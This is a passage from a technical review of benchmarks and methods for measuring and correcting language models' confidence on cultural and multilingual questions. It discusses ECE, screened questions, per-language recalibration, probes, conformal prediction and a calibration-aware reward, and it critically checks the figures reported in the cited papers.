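The models' ranking changes with the language of the questions. Chen and colleagues score each language with an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-Pro-H outscored GPT-5.5 on the Chinese questions, 55.7 to 44.5, but GPT-5.5 led on the Japanese questions, 48.0 to 27.6. Both models were given the same questions, so differences in difficulty between the Chinese and Japanese sets can't explain the reversal. Chen and colleagues call this a locality effect and attribute it to how much text about each culture was in a model's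 training data.

The calibration test's prompt described each model as a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge and instructed it not to overstate what it knew. Most models got only 20–50% of their answers right when they stated more than 90% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 34.1 points for GPT-5.2 to 68.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. The expert role may have widened the gap between confidence and accuracy somewhat, but the gap is probably too large to come from the prompt alone.

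*KoSimpleQA* found similar overconfidence with 938 Korean questions on subjects from traditional holidays to television variety shows. The best model, HCX SEED-14B, answered 31.6% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 61.5 points. The model comes from Naver, the Korean company whose researchers helped build the benchmark. Step-by-step reasoning raised the model's accuracy to 34.0% and lowered its ECE to 55.8 points. The study covered only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well the strongest commercial systems would do.

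### When confidence hardly varies

These ECE figures contain less information than they seem to. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the absolute values in the ECE formula make no difference, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \mathrm{acc} = (1 - \mathrm{acc}) - (1 - \overline{\mathrm{conf}})$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{conf}}$ is average confidence and $\mathrm{acc}$ is accuracy. A model that puts nearly everything close to 100% therefore has an ECE close to its error rate.

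Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, found this problem on general questions. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at something to overrate their ability. The study gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four standard tests, for a total of 24,000 trials. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had the lowest accuracy, 23.3%, and the highest ECE, 72.6 points. Ghosh and Panday interpret this as a machine version of the human effect.

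The table compares ECE with the error rate in three studies. The error rate for *KoSimpleQA* covers only attempted questions, while the rate for *MSQA* includes unanswered ones. The *MSQA* rate comes from the main test because Chen and colleagues measured confidence separately.

| Study | Model | Error rate (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 34.1 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
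| | Doubao-2.0-Lite | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| | Qwen3-Next | 75.1 | 68.2 |
| *KoSimpleQA* | HCX SEED-14B | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| | Gemma 3-27B | 71.7 | 70.0 |
| | Llama 3.1-70B | 84.3 | 71.4 |
| | Qwen 3-32B | 89.4 | 81.9 |
| Ghosh and Panday | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.6 | 12.2 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1 | 27.2 |
| | Kimi K2 | 76.7 | 72.6 |

In most rows the two numbers differ by less than 8 points. Weak models will therefore look worse calibrated than strong ones even if no model's stated confidence reflects its accuracy. If every model always stated 97% confidence, overconfidence would equal 97 minus accuracy, and plotting it against accuracy would show a perfect "Dunning-Kruger effect". *KoSimpleQA* reports a strong correlation between performance and calibration, much of which probably results from the same arithmetic.

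GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the exceptions, with an ECE at least 12 points below the error rate. They must have stated lower confidence at least some of the time, but that doesn't show discrimination, which means stating lower confidence on wrong answers than on correct ones. Ghosh and Panday report correlations between confidence and correctness of only 0.01 to 0.18.

The Dunning-Kruger study's results call for caution. Kimi K2 got 6.6% right on HellaSwag, a four-option test where guessing would get 25%, so the software may have misread its answers. The paper also reports an impossible standard deviation of 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence scores, and treats it as evidence that the model adapts its confidence to difficulty. Scores between 0 and 100 that average 86 can have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{86 \times 14} \approx 34.7$. Even among the four models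 tested, the pattern of less accurate models being more overconfident has an exception, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was both more accurate and more overconfident than Claude Haiku 4.5.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE of 39.1 points on *MSQA* is also odd, because the model failed to give the right answer only 32.1% of the time in the main test. An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, so Gemini probably did worse under the calibration prompt than in the main test.

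### Hard questions

LifeEval, in which models guess how long a person will live, avoids some of these problems because US life tables give the true chance that each guess is close enough. Each model is given the person's sex and minimum age and must guess to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, but later changed the LifeEval scoring rule to use the true chances.

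The models were far too confident at the 1-year range but underconfident at the 20-year range, where average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. From the 1-year to the 20-year range, the true chance rose by 82 percentage points, while confidence rose by only 46. A straight line through these two results crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at a true chance of about 66%.

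The same line predicts about 51% confidence on questions that a model gets right 40% of the time. On *MSQA*, many models had accuracy around 40%, but their stated confidence was 90% or more. The comparison is rough because the tests used different models, but it suggests that the hard-easy effect measured by LifeEval explains only a small part of the overconfidence about culture.

A likely reason is that the difficulty of a LifeEval question is clear from its wording. Guessing a lifespan to within one year is obviously harder than guessing it to within twenty. But the wording of a question about a condolence envelope doesn't show that the custom is poorly documented, and a model may produce the familiar but incorrect *chō-musubi* as readily as a correct answer.

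Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, used the visible clues much better than ordinary chat models. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 3.7 points on LifeEval, against 15.0 for the six chat models. Their guesses scored only slightly higher, averaging 54.2% against 52.8%, where perfect guessing would get 56.8%, so the difference lay mostly in the confidence. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of success was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. That is encouraging for questions whose difficulty a model can work out. The *KoSimpleQA* results are less encouraging for obscure facts, since the best model still had an ECE of 55.8 points after reasoning.

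### Screened questions

Most of these benchmarks leave out questions that models answer easily. *KoSimpleQA* kept a question only if at least one of four commercial models failed it. Chen and colleagues tested their candidate questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao. Human reviewers then checked the questions that the models usually got right, and could revise, replace or reclassify them. This filtering makes a test better at distinguishing between strong models, but it also makes a model look less calibrated than it is.

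Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 900 right. Other models tend to answer the same questions correctly, so screening out the questions they get right might remove 80% of this model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. That leaves 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones, an accuracy of 69%. The model now appears overconfident by 21 percentage points, although its confidence matched its accuracy on the original set.

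Screening can distort comparisons as well. A model that resembles one of the screening models loses more of its right answers than an unrelated one. This may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, since no Gemini model was used to screen *MSQA*. Screening can also hide differences between cultures. Models probably know more about the English-speaking world than about Thailand, but screening removes more questions about the culture they know better. GPT-5.5 scored 58.8 on the English questions and 58.5 on the Thai ones, but these scores are little evidence of how it would do on typical questions from either culture.

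Screening alone does not account for the overconfidence. It added 21 points in the example, whereas *MSQA* and *KoSimpleQA* report gaps of 34 to 92. But their ECE figures describe difficult, selected questions, so they are unsuitable for estimating how overconfident a model is when an ordinary user asks about local customs.

### More samples, web search and translation

Chen and colleagues also tried three ways to get better answers without retraining the models. The first was to ask each question up to 32 times. A question passed under "Best-of-N" if any of the N answers was right, and failed under "Worst-of-N" if any was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's Best-of-N score rose well above its single-answer score, while its Worst-of-N score was much lower. They conclude that the model sometimes gives the right answer but does not do so reliably.

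A high Best-of-N score is weak evidence of knowledge, though. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 32 will be right. By the same arithmetic, a model with a 95% chance of being right on each attempt has an 81% chance of making at least one error in 32. Someone also has to pick the right answer out of the 32, and a shopper who doesn't know the custom can't do that.

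GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-Lite gained only 4–5 points when they received web search results before answering, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. Chen and colleagues say the gains were small because search engines index local sources poorly and models sometimes fail to use the evidence they get. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 39.0% right in the main test without search, so the search experiment must have used harder questions or different conditions. It also used only one search pipeline, and a better one connected to local archives might help more.

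A further experiment compared search with translation:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Original language, no search | 21.1 |
| English translation, no search | 25.5 |
| Original language, with search | 25.9 |
| English translation, with search | 25.8 |

Translating the question into English helped almost as much as searching the web. Because translation adds no facts, this suggests that the model already contains some of the missing answers, which may be stored in a form that an English question retrieves more easily. Still, the model failed to answer about three quarters of the questions correctly in every condition.

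### Abstention in two Claude models

Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on *MSQA* more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. Its share of wrong answers was 12.4 points lower, and its share of right answers was 8.6 points lower.

If the two models differed only in how often they abstained, the newer one would have withheld 41 right answers for every 59 wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 58.5% of the questions it attempted, so withholding its answers at random would have removed about 59 right ones for every 41 wrong. The extra abstentions were therefore better than random at catching errors, but they also removed many right answers.

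Chen and colleagues do not break down abstention by language, but their F-scores indicate where the change took place:

| Language | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 43.9 | 11.3 |
| Thai | 51.0 | 16.9 |
| Russian | 59.0 | 30.8 |
| English | 62.1 | 58.4 |
| Spanish | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Malay | 39.6 | 39.1 |
| French | 67.8 | 68.9 |
| Korean | 56.4 | 62.8 |
| Japanese | 35.5 | 42.0 |
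| Indonesian | 48.5 | 61.3 |
| Portuguese | 50.0 | 67.3 |

Scores fell steeply in Chinese, Thai and Russian, and changed little or rose in the other languages. Abstention must account for part of the fall. If Claude Opus 4.7 had attempted every question in those three languages, its wrong answers there would have made up about 26% of all questions in the benchmark, but it answered only 21.7% wrongly across all eleven languages.

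The newer model seems to have abstained more in Chinese, Thai and Russian, even though the older model was weakest in Japanese and Malay. This is strange if abstention reflects ignorance, because a more cautious model should then abstain most in the languages where its predecessor did worst. The comparison can't isolate a cause, because the two releases may differ in training data, in how Anthropic trained them to handle doubt, and in how they respond to particular languages or prompts. The overall figures also don't show that the newer model is much less useful to someone who asks in Thai than to someone who asks in Portuguese.

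*KoSimpleQA* offers a cleaner example because it changed only the language of the questions. HCX SEED-14B declined 6.1% of them in Korean and 44.9% in English translation. Turning on step-by-step reasoning cut the English rate to 0.6% and raised correct answers in English from 8.5% to 15.3%. So how often this model abstained depended heavily on the language and on whether reasoning was on, and it declined some questions it could answer.

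### African, Arabic and South Asian knowledge

*MSQA* leaves out Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and every other African or South Asian language. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, on Nigeria. They asked the same 100 questions about population and health statistics for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, each in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá.

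With questions in English, the eight models averaged 49–50% on the UK and US and 20% on Nigeria. The three strongest models reached 66–79% on the UK and US, but no model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. Because the questions match across countries, these results are better evidence of a knowledge gap than results from a set of screened questions from different cultures. Afolabi and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so the study can't show whether the models were more overconfident about Nigeria.

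The gap may come partly from how recent the facts are, not only from Nigeria's thin presence in training text. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from one survey whose final report appeared in 2025, possibly too late for some of the models to have trained on it. Afolabi and colleagues counter that models did no better on questions from the 2006 census, but there are only three of those. They also conclude that the missing facts are absent from the models, because letting a model answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed accuracy by less than 2 points. That result rules out trouble with writing the answer, but the models could still store facts that they fail to retrieve, which Calderon and colleagues found to be common for facts from Wikipedia.

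Scores depend heavily on what counts as cultural knowledge. In a separate test on all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 95.8% of the culture questions, 97.7% of the politics questions and only 26.0% of the statistics questions. The easier questions concerned prominent facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, so a test limited to them would overstate how well the model knows Africa.

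Other African tests focus more on language. *AfriNORM* (2026), which covers social norms and taboos, reports high accuracy in English and much lower accuracy in Yorùbá for GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), which has 7,500 question-answer pairs in 15 African languages, found that open models answered almost none of its open-ended image questions correctly when they were in a local language. A model that can apply a norm in English but not in Yorùbá has some of the knowledge it needs. Its errors are still systematic, but the remedy may be to improve its Yorùbá rather than teach it more about Yorùbá customs.

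Arabic poses a similar problem within one language. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports that models' cultural reasoning in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, often fails to carry over to the dialects people speak. A confidence score checked only in the standard language may therefore mislead someone who writes in dialect.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured a Qwen model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of its stated confidence. The model was more than 99% confident on over half of the Arabic questions but got only 52.0% of those right, compared with 65.6% of the English questions above the same threshold. The two sets contain different questions, so the 14-point gap may not be due to language, but accepting only answers above 99%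 confidence would have let through many wrong answers in both. Recalibrating each language separately can reduce such gaps.

For South Asia, *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) tests six models on factual questions and uses a seventh, Gemma 3 12B, to mark each answer true or false against a reference. These marks measure accuracy, but measuring calibration would also require a confidence score for each answer.

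### Does more local data close the gap?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap depends strongly on how much native text a model has learned from, and that sampling, search and stated confidence do not remove it. They support this by comparing small models on the 84 French questions. CroissantLLM, which was trained with a focus on French, answered 11 correctly (13.1%), and a general Qwen model of the same size answered 3 (3.6%). These counts are small and the models differ in more than their data, and Chen and colleagues call the result trend evidence.

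*KoSimpleQA* provides stronger support. HCX SEED-14B, a Korean model, got twice as many questions right as Llama 3.1-70B, which is five times its size and did better on a test that mostly covers English-speaking culture. Kanana 1.5-2.1B, also Korean, scored 14.6%, compared with 10.5% for Qwen 3-32B. A larger share of Korean text in the training data is a plausible explanation, but it is unmeasured because developers rarely disclose that data.

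Local training doesn't always help. *NaijaFacts* tested N-ATLaS, an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers adapted to Nigerian languages with about 200,000 training examples in Igbo. It got 6% of the Nigerian questions right in Igbo. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) cites work on India in which regional models matched local norms no better than global ones.

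These results are consistent with each other if a model's local knowledge depends mainly on how many local facts are in its main training data, rather than on whether it is later trained to converse in the local language. Even a large amount of text may not be enough if the facts are in the wrong format. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models learn so few Nigerian statistics because the figures are in tables in PDF reports. Testing this properly would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the local data and one without.

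### When there is no agreed answer

All these measurements need an answer key, and the key can be wrong. *MSQA* lists among its sample errors a question about when Brazil became a kingdom, with 1916 as the reference answer. The correct year is 1815. If the answer key has the same error and it isn't just a misprint in the paper, a model that confidently answers 1815 is scored as confidently wrong. Another question is about the Portuguese expression for a quiet person, and the reference answer is "the cat ate your tongue", though Portuguese probably has more than one such idiom. If 5% of the key's answers were wrong, the ECE of a model that was always right and fully confident would rise by roughly 5 points. That is too little to explain the *MSQA* results but enough to matter for a good model.

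Grading depends more on human judgement when answers are longer. Abdoli and colleagues, who work for the data company Perle AI, had native speakers write 103 prompts about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, 53 of them on culture, and grade the models' answers, with one person grading each answer. Models scored much better on the Egyptian prompts, but the Egyptian and Iraqi graders also differed in leniency, so the models' knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Using models as graders doesn't solve this, because four of the five that the study tried were more lenient than the human experts, and all five agreed with the experts less on culture than on language. Lenient grading raises measured accuracy, which makes an overconfident model look better calibrated.

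Some questions have no single right answer. Chen and colleagues avoided them by requiring one objective answer per question. A question about which knot to use can meet that requirement, but one about how much money to put in the envelope perhaps cannot. People from the same town may disagree about the amount, and their answers may depend on their age, religion or how well they knew the person who died.

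*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) tests JEV, a model that chooses between options without writing text. The researchers asked it about cultural values in Arabic and English, with Saudi and American personas. JEV was less confident in Arabic, which might help to flag answers that rest on less evidence. But a question about values has no correct option, so accuracy is undefined, and so is calibration in the usual sense. The paper suggests comparing the model's probabilities with the answers of real Saudi respondents in surveys such as the Arab Barometer.

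This would change what the numbers mean. If 60% of Saudi respondents choose one option and 40% another, a model that matches them perfectly gives 60% to the first. That 60% describes disagreement among people, so it would stay the same however much the model learned. A system that searches the web whenever confidence is below 70% would search for this question every time and never find an answer that settles it.

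## Experiments that adjust confidence after training

When a question does have an agreed answer, graded examples can show how often a model is wrong about a particular group, and researchers can use that error rate to correct its confidence. Chen and colleagues tried this in 2024, in the paper that measured grouping loss in language models. (They are a different team from the one behind *MSQA*.)

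### Nationality and popularity

The team used YAGO, a public knowledge base, to write about 10,000 test questions on each of three subjects: when a person was born, who founded a business, and who composed a piece of music. They also recorded details such as a person's nationality and each entry's popularity, measured by the number of Wikipedia links to it.

Mistral-7B's confidence in its answers about birth years, measured by agreement among repeated answers, looked well calibrated when one reliability diagram covered all 5,000 people. Separate diagrams for each nationality showed that calibration was adequate for American and French people but poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Confidence was also less reliable for people with few Wikipedia links.

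To correct this, the team ran each question through the model and saved its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the question in the model's top layer. A decision tree then sorted the questions into eight groups, or leaves, using the cut-offs on those numbers that best separated overconfident answers from underconfident ones. The team fitted a separate isotonic regression in each leaf. The tree assigns a new question to a leaf, and that leaf's regression adjusts the model's confidence. Nationality and popularity aren't inputs to the tree, so researchers don't have to list the groups in advance, as they would for multicalibration.

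Half of the questions went into fitting the tree and the calibrators, and the other half into testing them. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, with all values multiplied by 100:

| Questions and type of confidence | Measure | Before | One calibrator | One per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composers, repeated answers | Brier score | 24.17 | 20.27 | 18.98 |
| | Grouping loss | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.0 |
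| Composers, stated confidence | Brier score | 128.47 | 34.10 | 26.61 |
| | Grouping loss | 9.55 | 9.13 | 0.89 |
| Birth years, repeated answers | Brier score | 11.43 | 10.25 | 10.21 |
| | Grouping loss | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

A Brier score of 128 is impossible under the definition used so far. The paper probably counts each squared error twice, once for "right" and once for "wrong", so its values need to be halved before they are compared with others.

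With repeated answers on composers, the single calibrator improved the Brier score but slightly raised the grouping loss, probably because merging neighbouring confidence levels put more dissimilar answers under the same score. With stated confidence, it lowered the grouping loss only slightly. The eight calibrators reduced the measured grouping loss on composers to zero with repeated answers and to 0.89 with stated confidence. They helped most where the grouping loss was largest, and made almost no difference on birth years. A few groups may be enough. For a larger model, Llama 13B, two leaves lowered the score on composers from 30.62 to 26.52, and eight leaves lowered it only a little further, to 26.01.

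The method did worse than a single calibrator on two sets of open-ended questions, one about common misconceptions and one about medicine. Chen and colleagues conclude that it suits questions about named entities, but too little data could also explain the result. These sets had at most 1,000 questions each, so with the same split a leaf would have had about 60 training questions. Calibration loss was also higher with eight calibrators than with one on two equally small sets of short factual questions, which is consistent with overfitting.

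After the correction, the calibration curves for different nationalities moved closer to the diagonal but did not reach it. So a system can learn from graded examples that it is less reliable on some groups, even if nobody names the groups. The models' answers about Indian and Chinese people did not change.

### Recalibration across languages

Newer experiments mostly define groups by language. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions in over 100 languages. On exam questions that people had translated into 14 other languages, Llama 3.1 8B got 61.2% right in English and an average of 41.5% right in the other languages. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.80 to 0.64.

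A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and its token probabilities normally come from the final layer. Zhou and colleagues also applied the model's output step to every earlier layer and recorded the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer. For each language, they kept the layers with a lower ECE than the final layer and averaged those layers' probabilities. They could then add an isotonic calibrator for each language. The answer always came from the final layer, so accuracy could not change.

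| Model | Source of confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Final layer | 43.2 | 22.4 | 0.230 | 0.64 |
| | Final layer, one calibrator for all languages | 43.2 | 20.2 | 0.226 | 0.63 |
| | Layers chosen by language | 43.2 | 6.0 | 0.205 | 0.73 |
| | Layers and calibrator chosen by language | 43.2 | 3.1 | 0.205 | 0.69 |
| Aya 8B | Final layer | 48.8 | 24.4 | 0.305 | 0.68 |
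| | Final layer, one calibrator for all languages | 48.8 | 9.2 | 0.220 | 0.68 |
| | Layers chosen by language | 48.8 | 11.4 | 0.227 | 0.68 |
| | Layers and calibrator chosen by language | 48.8 | 3.5 | 0.215 | 0.67 |

The ECE figures are hard to trust. The gap in a bin can't be larger than the average error of the answers in it, and an average error can't exceed the root of the average squared error. Hence

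$$\mathrm{ECE} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - o_i| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Brier}}$$

The paper reports an ECE of 39.8 points for Mistral on Hindi questions, but the reported Brier score of 0.062 limits the ECE to at most 25. Several other entries also have an ECE too high for their Brier score. Perhaps the study averaged its bins without weighting them by size, so a bin with three answers counted as much as one with 900. The Brier score and AUROC are safer to compare because they don't use bins.

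The Brier scores improve less than the ECE does. If Llama had given its average accuracy in each language as its confidence on every question in that language, its Brier score would have been about 0.235, judging by its accuracy on a separate set of questions. The final layer's Brier score of 0.230 is barely better. Choosing layers by language lowers the score to 0.205, so the new confidence contains some information about individual answers.

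The AUROC results support this for Llama. The paper averages its metrics over languages, and an increasing function fitted to one language doesn't change how answers in that language are ranked by confidence. Knowing that Llama is weak in Yoruba therefore can't raise its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. The earlier layers must contain information about which answers are right that is missing from the final layer's probabilities. AUROC rose even more for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, from 0.65 to 0.79. It didn't rise for Aya, so for that model the method corrected the level of confidence without making wrong answers easier to identify.

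The study didn't try a separate calibrator for each language on the final layer alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement in calibration comes from the layers. In the two-culture example, separate calibrators alone removed the whole gap.

The method used 1,000 labelled questions per language. When Zhou and colleagues used only 500 to choose the layers, they selected nearly the same ones (an overlap of 0.88, where 1 means identical), but with 100 the overlap dropped to 0.51. They didn't report how much worse the confidence estimates became with fewer questions.

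Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured the benefit of labelled data more directly. They tested 25 decision models, which choose from a list of options and give each one a probability that other software can act on. On the same questions in 13 other languages, accuracy averaged 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence averaged only 1.8 points lower. In Tamil the drops were 7.8 and 5.0 points, and a confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave only 90%.

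Du and colleagues then fitted a temperature for each language on varying numbers of labelled questions. The table shows ECE in percentage points:

| | Unadjusted | English temperature | 50 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 13 languages | 4.10 | 3.84 | 4.14 | 3.17 | 2.92 |
| All models, Tamil | 4.98 | 3.88 | 3.97 | 2.99 | 2.73 |
| Two Qwen3.5 models, 13 languages | 4.84 | 13.58 | 9.71 | 9.12 | 8.89 |

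Adjusting confidence with 50 labels was no better on average than leaving it unadjusted, while 200 labels gave most of the benefit of 500. Two hundred is a modest number to collect for a language with many speakers, but the method made two of the 25 models worse even with 500 labels. Accuracy stayed the same in every case. The models' AUROC was 0.895 on the English versions of the Tamil questions and 0.853 on the Tamil versions, and rescaling all the scores with one temperature is unlikely to reduce that difference much.

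Using one temperature per language also leaves differences in calibration between subjects uncorrected. Before adjustment, the ECE in Tamil was 4.98 points with all questions pooled, but 9.5 when Du and colleagues calculated it separately for 17 kinds of task and averaged the results. Some of the increase is noise from small samples, and the rest arises because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel when questions are pooled, as in the two-culture example. Overconfidence on knowledge questions was 8.4 points higher in Tamil than in English, whereas on reasoning questions confidence fell about as much as accuracy did.

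The labelled questions also have to resemble what users ask. On one reading test, the models answered 83.5% of the questions correctly when a person had translated them into Tamil, and 92.6% when a language model had. They were overconfident by 3.9 points on the human translations and 0.6 on the machine ones. A developer who built a calibration set by machine translation could conclude that Tamil needed hardly any correction.

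Only further training changed the answers. After training on 24,000 English examples, the base model Qwen3.8 was 19.6 points less accurate in Tamil than in English. Replacing 2,000 of the examples with Tamil ones reduced the gap to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9.

Both studies largely compare translations of the same questions, so they measure a model's reliability in Tamil or Yoruba rather than its knowledge of Tamil or Yoruba customs. A calibrator fitted to exam questions translated into Japanese could still assign far too much confidence to answers about the condolence envelope.

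### Languages with no labelled answers

A thinly documented community may have no graded answers, so the correction has to come from somewhere else. Using the English temperature worked fairly well for 21 of the 25 models that Du and colleagues tested. For those 21, it reduced ECE about two thirds as much as 500 labels in the target language did. But averaged over all the models and the 13 languages, it overcorrected, turning 2.7 points of overconfidence into 2.1 points of underconfidence.

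Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, borrowed a probe instead of a temperature. The probe takes a weighted average of the activations in all layers and converts it into a probability that the answer is right. They trained it on a model's answers to French questions and tested it on five other languages without any further training. For comparison, they trained another probe on each target language. These are the results for Qwen3 8B on open-ended factual questions, reading the activations at the end of the answer:

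| Language | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own probe | ECE, French probe | ECE, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 12 | 12 |
| Spanish | 18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 20 | 11 |
| Russian | 13 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 16 | 11 |
| Polish | 16 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 24 | 11 |
| English | 26 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 22 | 13 |
| Japanese | 12 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 16 | 7 |

In Spanish and Russian, the French probe ranked answers about as well as probes trained on each language, but in Japanese it lost most of its advantage over chance. The source language also matters, since a probe trained on English reached 0.78 in Japanese. The Japanese figures are less certain because the language model that graded the answers agreed less with human annotators in that language and tended to mark correct answers as wrong.

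The level of confidence transferred less predictably. With Llama 3.1 8B, the French probe still had an AUROC of 0.77 on the Spanish version of these questions, but its ECE was 54 points, against 12 for a probe trained on Spanish. Llama got 27% right in French and 24% in Spanish, so this failure isn't explained by Kyriakou and colleagues' suggestion that calibration transfers best between languages in which the model is about equally accurate. A developer without graded Spanish answers couldn't detect the miscalibration.

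A low ECE is easy to get without labels. Giving every Japanese answer a confidence of 18%, Qwen's accuracy in French, would produce an ECE of 6 points, better than the French probe's 16, but an AUROC of only 0.5. Without any training, Qwen's own token probabilities ranked its Japanese answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but their ECE was 56 points.

All six languages have plenty of written text, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect transfer to be worse for languages with less. The questions were also translations of the same English sets, so they tested the probe on new languages but not on new kinds of facts. The probe has not been tested on answers that substitute a familiar custom for a local one. If the model's activations look the same when it wrongly recommends the *chō-musubi* as when it correctly names a capital city, a probe trained on other subjects won't detect the error.

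### Conformal prediction and small groups

Some applications need a guaranteed error rate rather than an estimate. Conformal prediction provides one by returning a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure. A developer takes $N$ questions with known answers and gives each right answer a score that is higher when the model finds it less likely, for example 1 minus its probability. For an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score in position

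$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest. For a new question, the system returns every answer that scores at or below the cut-off.

With 99 graded questions and $\alpha = 10\%$, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its right answer's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off. This holds however badly calibrated the model is, but a poor model has to return larger sets. For the condolence envelope, the set might include both knots, which would show the shopper that the model can't settle the question.

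The 90% is an average over all users. If 80% of questions are about a well-covered culture and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, the other 20% can have a rate of only 70% and the guarantee still holds:

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90$$

The paper on adaptive conformal prediction found this kind of imbalance between questions about inventions and questions about landmarks. The standard method met its target for the two categories combined, but only the adaptive version came close to it within each one. A developer can't avoid the problem by requiring 90% for every individual question, because no method can guarantee that exactly from a finite sample without strong assumptions (*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, 2026).

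A common compromise, Mondrian conformal prediction, calculates a separate cut-off for each group from that group's own graded answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out a weakness of separate guarantees in a related setting, where the system answers or abstains and each group's limit on errors has a small chance of failing. If 20 independent groups each have a 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one group's limit fails is about 64%. The paper therefore applies a stricter test to each group, so the guarantee holds for all groups jointly, but the system can answer fewer questions.

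Even a single small group is a problem. With fewer than nine graded answers, the formula for a 90% guarantee gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, so the system has to return every possible answer. With exactly nine, the cut-off is the largest of the nine scores, which depends heavily on which questions the developer graded. The guarantee holds on average over such samples, but in one sample out of ten the true rate would be below about 77%. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports a similar failure in predictions about Alzheimer's patients, where the range calculated separately for one rare subgroup shrank to as little as a fifth of the reference width and missed the patients' true values.

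A developer can't set a useful cut-off for a group without graded answers from that group. The developer can apply the general cut-off, but its 90% guarantee doesn't apply to that group specifically, and measuring the group's actual rate would require the missing graded answers.

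## Experiments that train models to report calibrated confidence

Developers can train a model to state better-calibrated confidence instead of adjusting its confidence afterwards. This training usually rewards right answers too, so unlike most recalibration, it could change which knot the assistant recommends.

### The calibration reward

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question, software scores the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers of reasoning models usually give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under that reward a guess never costs anything, and a confident guess scores as well as a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for miscalibration. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With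 $o$ for the outcome, as in the Brier score, the reward is

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

A right answer at 95% confidence earns 0.9975. A wrong one earns −0.9025 at 95% and only −0.01 at 10%.

Let $p$ now be the chance that the answer is right (the Brier formulas earlier used $p$ and $q$ the other way round). The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

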